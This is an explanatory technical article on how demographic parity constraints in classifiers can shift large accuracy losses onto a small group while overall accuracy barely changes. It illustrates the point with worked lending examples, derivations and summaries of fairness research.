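# How a fairness constraint can cost a small group accuracy while overall accuracy barely changes

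## What a parity constraint asks of a classifier

A lender uses a statistical model to predict which of 1,000 loan applicants will repay. The applicants belong to two groups, one of 900 people and one of 100, and the lender adjusts the model to approve the same share of each. The share of correct predictions falls from 90% to 88% overall and from 90% to 70% in the smaller group.

The imaginary lender's adjustment is a standard one. It is an example of a parity constraint, which requires some rate to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups of people. Researchers in fair machine learning have proposed many such constraints over the past decade or so, mostly for models that help decide who gets credit, a job or medical care.

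### Groups and rates

A classifier takes a description of a person and returns one of two predictions. In the usual notation, X stands for the features in that description (income, debts, payment history) and S for the sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, that defines the groups being compared. Y is the true label and Ŷ is the model's prediction. For the lender, Y = 1 when an applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 when the model approves the loan, which is the favourable prediction. Some models instead predict default and code it as positive, so a "false positive" is a good borrower whom the lender turns away.

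The table sorts the applicants by what they would do and what the model predicts. The unconstrained baseline is the model the lender gets from the same task and objective without the constraint. The group of 900 has only one column because, in this example, the model's decisions for that group are the same with or without the constraint.

| | Group of 900, both models | Group of 100, unconstrained baseline | Group of 100, constrained model |
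|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 405 | 18 | 20 |
| Would repay, refused | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| Would default, approved | 45 | 8 | 30 |
| Would default, refused | 405 | 72 | 50 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 37.5% |
| Group accuracy | 90% | 90% | 70% |

A group's population share and base rate don't depend on the model. The population share is the fraction of the people scored who belong to the group, here 90% for the larger group and 10% for the smaller. The base rate is the fraction of the group's members whose true label is positive, which here means they would repay. In the larger group, 450 of the 900 members would repay, a base rate of 50%, compared with 20 of the 100 in the smaller group, a base rate of 20%.

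The selection rate is the fraction of a group that the model predicts positive. In the group of 100, the baseline approves 18 people who would repay and 8 who would default, so its selection rate is 26%. The true positive rate is the fraction of people who would repay that the model approves (18 of 20, or 90%), and the false positive rate is the same fraction for people who would default (8 of 80, or 10%). Group accuracy is the fraction of one group's members whom the model classifies correctly, which here is (18 + 72) / 100 = 90%. Overall accuracy is that fraction for all 1,000 people, so it is the average of the group accuracies weighted by population share. Group accuracy loss is a group's accuracy under the baseline minus its accuracy under the constrained model, which is 20 points for the smaller group.

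### Four kinds of equality

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

The baseline fails it, with a parity gap of 50 − 26 = 24 points. The constrained model meets it exactly.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two alternatives that use the true label. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan regardless of group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. A fourth criterion, equal accuracy across groups, is called "accuracy parity" in papers such as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019). The lender's baseline meets all four criteria except demographic parity, which is the only one its constrained model meets.

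That reversal follows from the base rates. If b is a group's base rate, its selection rate is

b × (true positive rate) + (1 − b) × (false positive rate).

If both groups have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, their selection rates must differ by 0.8 times the 30-point difference in base rates, which gives the 24 points in the table. Exact demographic parity and exact equalized odds can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves defaulters at the same rate as people who repay, which would make it useless. Approximate versions are easier to satisfy together. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) adjusted trained classifiers to simultaneously meet loose forms of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity (equal precision, the fraction of approved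 people who merit approval). They tested this on COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records, and ACSIncome, which comes from US census surveys, and report a drop in accuracy close to the smallest possible.

Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity on two grounds, and the table supports both. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They add that this can happen without ill will when a group has little training data. Second, parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A model that made no mistakes would approve 450 of the 900 and 20 of the 100, missing parity by 30 percentage points. A model that approves 50 of the 100, when only 20 would repay, makes at least 30 mistakes in that group, so its accuracy there is at most 70%. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes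 Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) notes that demographic parity takes no account of the error within each group.

The mistakes can also go in the other direction. Google's *Fairness*, a teaching page for developers, gives an example in which a university admits 16 of 80 majority applicants and 4 of 20 minority applicants, or 20% of each group. But 35 of the majority applicants and 15 of the minority applicants are qualified, so the university admits 46% of the qualified people in the larger group and 27% in the smaller. The decisions satisfy demographic parity but not equal opportunity. Google doesn't report accuracy for each group, but its counts imply that 61 of 80 decisions are right in the majority, about 76%, and 9 of 20 in the minority, or 45%. Here the small group has the higher base rate, and its errors are rejections of qualified applicants.

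The other criteria also miss some differences between groups. Suppose the lender's constrained model approved 18 people in the group of 100 who would repay and 32 who would default. Demographic parity and equal opportunity would both hold, but the group's false positive rate would be 40%, against 10% in the larger group, and its accuracy would be 66%. Equal group accuracy does not distinguish between kinds of error. A model that approved only 10 people in the smaller group, all of whom would repay, would be right about 90 of the 100, matching the larger group's accuracy, but it would refuse half of the smaller group's good borrowers.

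### Training under a constraint

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error. Constrained training looks for the smallest average error among models whose parity gap stays within a tolerance δ. For demographic parity, *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) sets the problem up this way:

minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y) subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)| ≤ δ.

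With δ = 0 the rates must match exactly, and a larger δ permits some gap. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) uses a more general objective that can weight false positives and false negatives differently. It treats equal opportunity the same way, with the true positive rate in place of the selection rate.

The objective is to minimise one minus overall accuracy, and the constraint contains only selection rates, so group accuracy appears in neither. Among the models within tolerance, the procedure therefore selects the one with the fewest total mistakes, whichever group they fall in. The lender could have closed its 24-point gap by lowering the larger group's selection rate instead, but only by refusing 216 more of that group's 900 people. This difference in head count is why the smaller group's selection rate tends to be the one that changes. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024)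 examined this tendency for groups of unequal size in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*.

Developers can enforce a parity constraint before, during or after training. Before training, they can change the data, for example by transforming the features until they carry little information about the sensitive attribute. During training, they can add the constraint, or a penalty for violating it, to the objective. After training, they can leave the model unchanged and adjust each group's threshold, the score above which the model predicts positive.

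Hardt and colleagues took the last route in a case study of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Their hypothetical lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of staying out of default, so a bad loan costs it about four and a half times as much as turning away a good borrower. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Group thresholds that met equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures measure profit and would differ for a lender that lost less on bad loans, but they show that a parity constraint can also cause a large overall loss. Whether that loss is as small as the two points in the opening example depends on the groups' sizes and on how the lender weighs its mistakes.

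### Models that may use the attribute and models that may not

Separate thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides. A model is attribute-aware if it may use the sensitive attribute when it predicts, and attribute-blind if it may not. Developers of an attribute-blind model can still use the attribute during training, as *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) specifies, and they need it to measure the parity gap. Blindness alone does not produce parity. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) points out that other features correlate with the attribute. A model can learn from those features much of what it would have learned from the attribute itself.

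The law often determines which kind a developer can build. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) bars US creditors from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, except where other law permits or requires it. Separate cut-offs by race would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Medicine is more permissive, and Yang and colleagues give the example of diseases whose risk differs by sex. Meanwhile, the legal pressure on lenders to monitor their results by group has weakened. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from the same regulation on April 22, 2026, and declared that the underlying statute does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning liability for a practice's unequal results without proof of intent. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration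 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the changes in court in October.

Attribute-aware and attribute-blind models respond differently to the same constraint. Yang and colleagues compare the best possible rule with and without the constraint, so their results don't depend on a particular algorithm or sample. In an attribute-aware model, the constraint raises the threshold for the group that the baseline favours and lowers it for the other, so the targeted rate never rises in the favoured group and never falls in the other. An attribute-blind model has to treat people with identical features identically. It can be stricter with the favoured group only by being stricter with everyone whose features resemble that group's, including some members of the other group, whom Yang and colleagues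 call "masked" candidates. If enough masked candidates lose approval, selection rates fall in both groups. This is a case of levelling down, which means reaching parity by making some group worse off without making another better off.

### Smaller, disadvantaged, discriminated against

The lender's group of 100 is both the minority and the disadvantaged group. "Minority" means only that it has the smaller share of the population, and "disadvantaged" means that the unconstrained model gives it the favourable prediction less often. Yang and colleagues also define the disadvantaged group by the model's own rates, using whichever rate the constraint targets. They note that an attribute-aware and an attribute-blind model for the same population can have different disadvantaged groups. A model's predictions can't establish whether a society has discriminated against a group, which is a question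 for historians and courts.

A change to the example shows that the minority need not be the disadvantaged group. Suppose 80 of the 100 would repay, and the baseline keeps its true positive rate of 90% and its false positive rate of 10%. It now approves 72 + 2 = 74 of them, compared with half of the larger group, so the 900 are now the disadvantaged group. To bring the smaller group's approval rate down to 50%, the lender must refuse 24 people whom the baseline approved, at least 22 of whom would have repaid. Accuracy in the smaller group again falls from 90% to 70% at best. This time the errors harm people who would have repaid but are refused a loan, whereas before they harmed people who were given a loan they could not repay.

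In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues studied, Asian borrowers are a small group, and the scores were less accurate for them than for the white majority. Asian Americans also have a long history of legal exclusion in the United States. Yet under a single cut-off, creditworthy Black borrowers had much more trouble qualifying than creditworthy white or Asian borrowers. A model can therefore predict a small group less accurately without disadvantaging it.

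Women are the familiar example of a group that has faced discrimination but is not small in the general population. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) introduces demographic parity by comparing "minority" and "majority" job candidates, then illustrates it with the example that nearly one woman should get an offer for every man who does. Equal selection rates produce that result only if as many women apply as men. If 900 men and 100 women apply and half of each group is selected, 450 men and 50 women get offers.

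## How overall accuracy hides a small group's loss

The smaller group's 20-point loss lowered the lender's overall accuracy by only 2 points, because overall accuracy weights each group by its population share.

### The weighted average

Write p for the minority's population share. The majority's share is then 1 − p, and the weighted average is

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × (majority accuracy) + p × (minority accuracy).

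*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* writes the same identity with error rates and notes that the overall error can stay small even if the minority's is large. Now suppose the lender scores the same people with the unconstrained baseline and with the constrained model. The share p is the same both times, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves

change in overall accuracy = (1 − p) × (majority change) + p × (minority change).

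For the lender, overall accuracy changes by 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−20) = −2 points. With more than two groups, the sum includes each group's change in accuracy multiplied by that group's share.

Each group's weight in overall accuracy depends on its share of the test data, and these weights can affect the result more than the choice of model does. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) compares tools that guess race or ethnicity from a person's name, using 17,998 names from a sample that deliberately includes extra minority voters. On that sample, rethnicity scored 73.7% and predictrace scored 63.5%. Reweighting the same group accuracies to US census proportions, with White people at 61%, gave rethnicity 70.4% and predictrace 80.5%. The ranking reversed even though the tools' guesses were the same. Similarly, if the lender's test set had included equal numbers from each group, overall accuracy would have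 dropped by 10 points instead of 2.

### How large a loss can hide

If the majority's accuracy stays the same and overall accuracy falls by d points, the minority has lost d/p points, where p is the minority's share of the data. If the majority gains g points, overall accuracy doesn't change if the minority loses g × (1 − p)/p points. The table gives the minority's loss in each case for d = 1 and g = 1, and the overall drop that a 10-point minority loss would cause.

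| Minority's population share | Minority loss if overall accuracy falls 1 point and the majority is unchanged | Minority loss that a 1-point majority gain cancels | Overall drop if the minority loses 10 points and the majority is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 9 points | 1 point |
| 5% | 20 points | 19 points | 0.5 points |
| 2% | 50 points | 49 points | 0.2 points |

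Rounding alone can hide a loss of nearly 20 points for a minority with a 5% share, because two overall accuracies that both round to 88% can differ by almost a full point. At a 2% share, a model that used to classify 90% of the minority correctly could get every minority member wrong, and overall accuracy would fall by only 1.8 points. A group can't lose more accuracy than it had, which limits d/p. If overall accuracy falls by 5 points and the minority is 2% of the population, most of the drop must come from the majority.

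Other averages hide offsetting changes too. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on AI-generated survey respondents, points out that a synthetic sample can match a population's average while being wrong about every subgroup, if the errors cancel out.

Whether a constraint can raise the majority's accuracy depends on the baseline. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, proved that if a model's inputs reveal each person's group, the rule with the lowest overall error also gives each group the lowest error those inputs allow. The rule can treat the groups separately, so it never has to raise one group's error to lower the other's. A constrained model with the same inputs can't be more accurate than this rule for the majority, so the minority can have lost at most d/p.

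An attribute-blind model applies one rule to everyone. Its best overall rule may be a compromise between the groups, and a constraint could push that compromise towards the majority. If the baseline already had the highest overall accuracy available, the total can't rise, so the minority must lose at least (1 − p)/p points for each point the majority gains, where p is the minority's share of the population. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) makes a similar argument about errors that come from estimating a model on limited data. At most one group can benefit from those errors, and a small total loss can hide a larger shift in errors from one group to the other.

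The unconstrained models trained as baselines are often not the best available. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained more than 10,000 models, mostly on prediction tasks from US census surveys. Some of the fairness methods produced models with higher test accuracy than unconstrained models of the same type, possibly because the fairness methods used far more computing time. When a constrained model has that kind of advantage, overall accuracy can stay the same or rise while the minority group loses accuracy.

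### Equal selection rates do not rule it out

A lender that checks both overall accuracy and the parity gap can still miss the small group's loss of accuracy. In the table, Model A is the constrained model from the opening example, and Model B is another model for the same 1,000 applicants.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 900: would repay, approved | 405 | 415 |
| Group of 900: would repay, refused | 45 | 35 |
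| Group of 900: would default, approved | 45 | 35 |
| Group of 900: would default, refused | 405 | 415 |
| Group of 100: would repay, approved | 20 | 10 |
| Group of 100: would repay, refused | 0 | 10 |
| Group of 100: would default, approved | 30 | 40 |
| Group of 100: would default, refused | 50 | 40 |
| Selection rate, each group | 50% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Accuracy in the group of 900 | 90% | 92.2% |
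| Accuracy in the group of 100 | 70% | 50% |

Both models classify 880 people correctly and approve exactly half of each group. But Model B approves half of the smaller group's good borrowers and half of its defaulters, which is no better than tossing a coin. The smaller group's accuracy is 40 points below the baseline, twice the loss that d/p gives for a 2-point overall drop, because the larger group's accuracy has risen by 2.2 points. Another model could do even worse by approving 50 defaulters in the smaller group and none of its good borrowers, for an accuracy of 30%. If it still approved half of the larger group and classified 850 of its members correctly, its overall accuracy and selection rates would be the same as Model B's.

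The parity gap doesn't reveal this loss because, as Hardt and colleagues pointed out, it doesn't depend on which members of each group are approved. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a hiring example in which auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates, but the firms take less care to invite the strongest ones.

Real training methods also reach similar scores while changing different people's predictions. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) applied several methods to five datasets and tuned them to similar accuracy and parity. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose prediction changed under at least one method had it changed under all of them. The comparison doesn't measure accuracy by group, but it shows that accuracy and parity scores don't determine which people a constraint affects.

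### Gaps, low accuracy and lower selection rates

An accuracy gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between two groups, and it can exist without any constraint. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for low average error combined with high error in some small group. A group accuracy loss is the drop in one group's accuracy from one model to another. If a lender's model is correct for 90% of the majority and 75% of the minority both before and after the lender imposes a constraint, the gap is 15 points and the loss is zero.

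The smaller group can also be the one with higher accuracy. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* reports results for a neural network that predicts income on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census in which women are about a third of the records. Based on the published totals, the network's error rate without any constraint works out to about 19.5% for men and 8% for women. A constraint could narrow that gap by making predictions for women less accurate, and an auditor who measured only the gap would record this as an improvement.

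A group's low accuracy doesn't prove that a fairness constraint reduced it. Liang and colleagues open with an imaginary hospital algorithm that diagnoses 90% of Blue patients correctly but only 50% of Red patients. The lower figure could reflect poor medical records, a disease that is harder to detect in Red patients, or a constraint. To tell whether a constraint is responsible, we would need to know the Red patients' accuracy under an unconstrained model. Conversely, a group whose accuracy falls from 97% to 91% may still have the highest accuracy of any group.

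Selection rates need to be considered separately from accuracy because they can rise or fall when accuracy falls. In the lender's smaller group, the selection rate rose from 26% to 50% as accuracy fell by 20 points. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) shows the advantaged group's selection rate falling steadily on the Adult dataset as the demographic parity constraint tightens. That hurts people who wanted the favourable prediction, but the drop alone isn't enough to tell how many of the new refusals were mistakes. If a lender approves 50 people in a group where only 20 would repay, approving fewer can make its decisions more accurate.

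Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, argue for separating the effect of selecting more or fewer people from the effect of choosing them less accurately. Model B shows both effects. Approving 50 people in the group of 100 caps the group's accuracy at 70%, so the higher selection rate accounts for at least 20 of the 40 points lost. The other 20 come from approving the wrong people. The distinction matters in practice because fairness methods can greatly change how many people a model selects. On Adult, where 23.9% of people have the positive label, Goethals and colleagues found that one method selected 0.5% of people and another 39.3%. The first would be about 76% accurate whoever it selected, because it rejects nearly everyone.

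### Choosing the baseline

The size of a group's accuracy loss depends on which unconstrained model is used as the baseline. An auditor must score the constrained and unconstrained models on the same people. A negative loss means the group's accuracy rose under the constraint.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses this comparison to define a "no-harm" condition, which requires that no group have a higher average error than it had under the unconstrained baseline. The paper then ranks models by how accuracy changed for each of two groups. The best models improve accuracy for both. Next are compromises, which help the group that started with lower accuracy and hurt the other, followed by models that hurt both. Models that help the group that started with higher accuracy and hurt the other are rejected as unacceptable.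 A model that hurts the minority and helps the majority is therefore unacceptable if the minority started with lower accuracy, but it counts as a compromise if the minority started with higher accuracy, as women did on Adult.

A weak baseline can hide a loss. Suppose a constrained model is right about 84% of the minority. That is a gain of 2 points over a carelessly trained baseline with 82% accuracy on the minority, but a loss of 6 points from a well-trained one with 90%. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, affects both accuracy and the differences between groups. When they tuned the baseline separately for each dataset, many of the fairness methods did not reliably beat it. They also chose the baseline by its accuracy in each group, picking the candidate that came closest to the best accuracy any candidate achieved for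 each group. Choosing on overall accuracy alone could favour a baseline that already performs poorly on the minority, which would make any later loss look smaller.

Cruz and Hardt construct a baseline in another way, which they call "unprocessing". They keep the scores that a constrained model assigns to people but reset each group's threshold to maximise accuracy, with no parity constraint. This allows a fair comparison between methods whose underlying models differ in quality, but it can miss part of a group's loss. Suppose the best unconstrained model classifies 90% of the minority correctly, the unprocessed model 86% and the constrained model 80%. The loss against the unprocessed model is 6 points, which isolates the effect of the thresholds. The loss against the best unconstrained model is 10 points, which also includes any damage that training under the constraint did to the scores.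 Either figure can be useful, but a reader needs to know which baseline produced it.

### The limit of the arithmetic

The identity holds for any two models, whichever group loses accuracy. The lender's overall accuracy would also have fallen by 2 points if both groups had lost 2 points, or if the larger group had lost 2.2 points and the smaller group had lost none. So d/p is how much a small group could have lost. A 1-point overall drop is not evidence that a 5% minority has lost 20 points.

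Sometimes the loss is spread evenly. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested a method that adjusts thresholds to meet equalized odds. Overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst-off group both fell by 13.3 points, with groups defined by combinations of attributes. The paper attributes this to levelling down, with accuracy falling by a similar amount in every group. In that case, the overall figure did not hide the worst-off group's loss. To show that a constraint has hurt the smaller group in particular, we need either accuracy figures for each group or an account of how training chooses among the models that satisfy the constraint.

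## Why demographic parity puts the error on the smaller group

Demographic parity tends to move the smaller group's selection rate because shifting it by one percentage point changes only one decision in the group of 100, compared with nine in the group of 900. How much accuracy the smaller group loses depends on how well the features predict each person's outcome. In the simplest case, they predict it perfectly.

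### The least error that parity allows

Suppose the lender's data reveal exactly who would repay. An unconstrained model then makes no mistakes, but a model that satisfies demographic parity must make some if the base rates differ. Its mistakes in a group are wrong approvals (of people who would default) and wrong refusals (of people who would repay). The group's error rate is the fraction of wrong approvals plus the fraction of wrong refusals. Its selection rate minus its base rate is the fraction of wrong approvals minus the fraction of wrong refusals. The sum of two fractions is never smaller than the difference between them, so

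group error rate ≥ |selection rate − base rate|.

Let r be the selection rate that both groups share under demographic parity, and let b₀ and b₁ be their base rates. Adding the inequalities for the two groups gives

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |r − b₀| + |r − b₁| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

The second step holds because the distance from b₀ to b₁ through r can't be shorter than the direct distance. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* proves this result, which applies to every model and training method. The lender's base rates are 50% and 20%, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 points, and at least one group's must be 15% or more. If the selection rates may differ, the minimum total falls by the gap between them, so a 10-point gap would lower it to 20 points.

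According to the paper, this minimum doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, although overall error does. In its example of a case that reaches the minimum, everyone in one group has a positive label and everyone in the other has a negative one. Approving everybody and refusing everybody both satisfy parity. The first policy gets the entire second group wrong and the other gets the entire first group wrong, so the groups' error rates add up to 100 points either way. But if the first group has 900 members and the second has 100, approving everybody is right 90% of the time and refusing everybody only 10%.

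### Choosing the common selection rate

With perfect information, the lender can reach the 30-point minimum at any common rate between 20% and 50%. Its overall error is then

0.9 × (0.5 − r) + 0.1 × (r − 0.2) = 0.43 − 0.8r.

Raising r by one percentage point removes nine wrong refusals among the 900 and adds one wrong approval among the 100, so the total error falls until r reaches 50%. Above 50%, the lender approves too many people in both groups, and the error rises.

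| Common selection rate | Accuracy in the group of 900 | Accuracy in the group of 100 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 100% | 73% |
| 35% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 47% | 97% | 73% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 70% | 97% |

At the rate that gives the highest overall accuracy, the smaller group's accuracy falls from 100% to 70%, while the larger group's stays at 100% and overall accuracy falls only to 97%. Parity would also have allowed each group to lose 15 points, but overall accuracy would then have been 12 points lower.

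The 47% row shows the result if the lender can make only 470 loans, the number a perfect unconstrained model would approve. The lender has to move 27 loans from people in the larger group who would repay to people in the smaller group who would default. Each group then has 27 mistakes, which is 3% of the larger group and 27% of the smaller.

A group can bear the whole loss even if it is only slightly smaller than the other. If the split were 51% to 49%, with the same base rates, overall error would still be lowest at the larger group's base rate. The smaller group would lose 30 points of accuracy and the larger group none. Using the smaller group's base rate instead would shift the whole loss to the larger group and raise overall error by just 0.6 points, from 14.7% to 15.3%.

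### A theorem about majorities

Lei and colleagues proved a general version of this result for any number of groups, as long as one group makes up more than half of the population. They write that group's share as 1/2 + δ and the tolerance on the parity constraint as ε. (In the training problem described earlier, δ was the tolerance.) For yes-or-no predictions, their theorem concerns the most accurate model within the tolerance. In that model, every group's selection rate satisfies

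|group's selection rate − majority's base rate| ≤ (1/2 + 1/(4δ)) × ε.

If ε is zero, every group's selection rate equals the majority's base rate, as in the example. Lei and colleagues measure the violation of parity by adding up the distance between each group's rate and the overall rate, over all groups and both predictions. With two groups, the total is twice the parity gap, so a one-point gap corresponds to ε = 0.02. For a majority of 90%, the theorem then puts both selection rates within 2.25 points of the majority's base rate. In that case, the lender's best model would approve 50% of the larger group and 49% of the smaller. The bound weakens as the majority shrinks, to 11 points for a majority of 55% and 51 points for a majority of 51%.

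The proof compares the best model with a simple competitor.

1. Each group's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate, and the tolerance keeps every group's selection rate within ε/2 of the overall selection rate, q. So the overall error is at least the average distance between the groups' base rates and q, weighted by population share, minus ε/2.
2. The competitor selects every group at the majority's base rate and makes only the mistakes that this requires. It satisfies parity exactly. Its overall error is the average distance between the groups' base rates and the majority's base rate, and the best model can't do worse.
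3. Let D be the distance between q and the majority's base rate. Moving the common rate from the majority's base rate to q takes it a distance D away from the majority, and brings it closer to any other group by at most D. The majority has a share of 1/2 + δ and the others together have 1/2 − δ, so the average distance rises by at least 2δD.
4. The first two steps limit that rise to ε/2, which means that D is at most ε/(4δ). Adding the ε/2 that may separate a group's own rate from q gives the bound.

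Many training methods penalise a different measure of dependence, such as mutual information, which is how much a person's group reveals about the prediction. For these methods, Lei and colleagues proved a weaker result. It limits only the average distance from the majority's base rate, weighted by population share, so a group with a 10% share could be up to ten times as far away as that limit.

### Where the theorem stops applying

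The largest group is guaranteed to avoid the error only if it has more than half of the people. With exact parity and perfect information, the best common rate is the weighted median of the base rates, which is the base rate reached at half the population when people are counted in order of their group's base rate. A group with more than half of the people always contains that midpoint, but the largest of several smaller groups may not. Suppose three groups have shares of 40%, 35% and 25% and base rates of 20%, 50% and 60%. The best common rate is 50%, the base rate of the middle group. The largest group loses 30 points of accuracy, the smallest loses 10 and the middle group loses none. With two groups of equal size, every rate between the two base rates gives the same overall error, so accuracy gives no reason to favour either group.

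The theorem also assumes that the features and the group together determine each person's label. Suppose instead that everyone in the larger group has a 40% chance of repaying and everyone in the smaller group has a 20% chance. The most accurate model refuses everybody. This already satisfies parity, so neither group loses accuracy. The common selection rate is 0% rather than the larger group's base rate of 40%.

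Lei and colleagues have another theorem that allows uncertain labels, but its measure of error is the gap between the model's probability of approving each person and that person's probability of repaying, not the number of mistakes. By that measure, the best way to treat someone with a 70% chance of repaying is to approve them with probability 70%, which would be wrong 42% of the time. Always approving them would be wrong 30% of the time. The theorem also requires that learning a person's features change the probability of each label by the same factor in every group. Lei and colleagues could not check this condition on their datasets because they have too many features.

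Finally, the theorem assumes that the developer can choose any rule, including one that uses the sensitive attribute. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, show how much a restriction can matter, using linear models that don't use this attribute. The models predict a number from features that vary more in one group than in the other. Any linear formula that uses the features produces more varied predictions in that group, so the only formula that satisfies demographic parity gives everybody the same prediction. Both groups therefore lose the benefit of the features.

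Chzhen and Schreuder also construct a more complicated attribute-blind rule that satisfies parity and moves both groups' predictions equally far, on average, from the best blind predictions. Parity therefore doesn't require an unequal loss, even for blind models. But they argue against using this rule in practice, because it has to predict each person's group and treats people badly when that prediction is wrong.

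### Thresholds when outcomes are uncertain

A real lender estimates who will repay. Let η be an applicant's probability of repaying, given their features and group. Approving the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and refusing is a mistake with probability η, so the most accurate unconstrained model approves everyone whose η is above 1/2. Reversing one of its decisions adds expected mistakes equal to twice the distance between η and 1/2. Reversing a close call therefore adds almost no expected mistakes, but each reversal adds more as the approval threshold moves further from 1/2.

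Suppose the smaller group has the lower selection rate. To narrow the gap by one point, the lender can approve one more person in the group of 100 or refuse nine more in the group of 900. If one option added fewer expected mistakes than the other, the lender could reduce the total by using more of it. At the optimum the two options must cost the same, which means that the smaller group's threshold has moved nine times as far as the larger group's. In general,

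threshold for group s = 1/2 ± t / (2 × P(S = s)),

where P(S = s) is the group's population share. The sign is plus for the advantaged group and minus for the disadvantaged one, and t is just large enough to bring the parity gap within the tolerance.

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, proved that when the unconstrained model exceeds the tolerance, the most accurate attribute-aware model has this form. If many people score exactly at the threshold, the model may have to choose among them at random. Zeng and colleagues turned the result into a training method, in which a developer estimates everyone's probability of a positive label with any standard algorithm, then searches for the value of t that meets the tolerance. The method takes the group shares from the data, so a lender whose data had equal numbers from each group would get equal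 shifts. Lei and colleagues' corrective method also changes the weight each group receives.

For an attribute-blind model, Yang and colleagues give a correction that depends on the mix of groups among people with the same features. It is proportional to

P(S = 1 | X = x) / P(S = 1) − P(S = 0 | X = x) / P(S = 0).

If S = 1 is the group with a 10% share, this expression equals 10 for features that only its members have and about −1.1 for features that only the larger group has, which is again a ratio of nine to one in size. For features that both groups share, the correction is between these values, so its total effect on each group depends on how the features overlap. The loss formulas below therefore apply only to attribute-aware models.

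### How much accuracy each group loses

To calculate how the new thresholds change accuracy, we need to know how many people have scores near 1/2. Suppose the density of scores is f in both groups and is constant between 1/2 and each group's new threshold. If f is 1, moving a group's threshold by 0.01 changes the decision for 1% of that group. Let g be the gap between the two groups' selection rates before the constraint, and let p again be the minority's share of the population.

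If the minority's threshold moves by m and the majority's by M, the selection rates change by fm and fM. Exact parity requires fm + fM = g. The threshold formula requires m/M = (1 − p)/p. Together these give

m = g(1 − p)/f and M = gp/f.

A reversed decision at distance u from 1/2 lowers expected accuracy by 2u. Adding up these costs from 0 to m, with density f, gives the minority a loss of fm². The same calculation for the majority gives fM², and weighting the two by population share gives the overall loss:

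- minority loss = g²(1 − p)²/f
- majority loss = g²p²/f
- overall loss = g²p(1 − p)/f.

Suppose the minority has a 10% share, its selection rate is 30 points below the majority's, and the density is 1. Demographic parity then moves the minority's threshold from 0.50 to 0.23 and the majority's from 0.50 to 0.53. The minority loses 7.3 points of accuracy and the majority loses 0.09, so overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points. Per member, the minority's loss is 81 times the majority's.

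Under demographic parity, 27 of every 1,000 applicants gain approval, all from the smaller group, and 27 lose it, all from the larger group. Those who lose approval were close calls, with repayment probabilities between 50% and 53%, so refusing them adds only 0.8 expected mistakes. Approving the 27 from the smaller group adds 7.3 expected mistakes, because their repayment probabilities are as low as 23%.

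With perfect information, by contrast, the minority lost 30 points and the majority none. Every changed decision then adds exactly one mistake, so the lender has no reason to stop after the first few and makes all the changes in the smaller group. When outcomes are uncertain, each change adds more expected errors as the threshold moves, and at some point the lender loses less accuracy by reversing a few close decisions in the larger group.

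The minority's loss of accuracy also rises with the square of the gap to be closed. If the lender left a gap of 10 points in this example, the minority would lose 3.2 points instead of 7.3. With perfect information, leaving the same gap would reduce its loss only from 30 points to 20.

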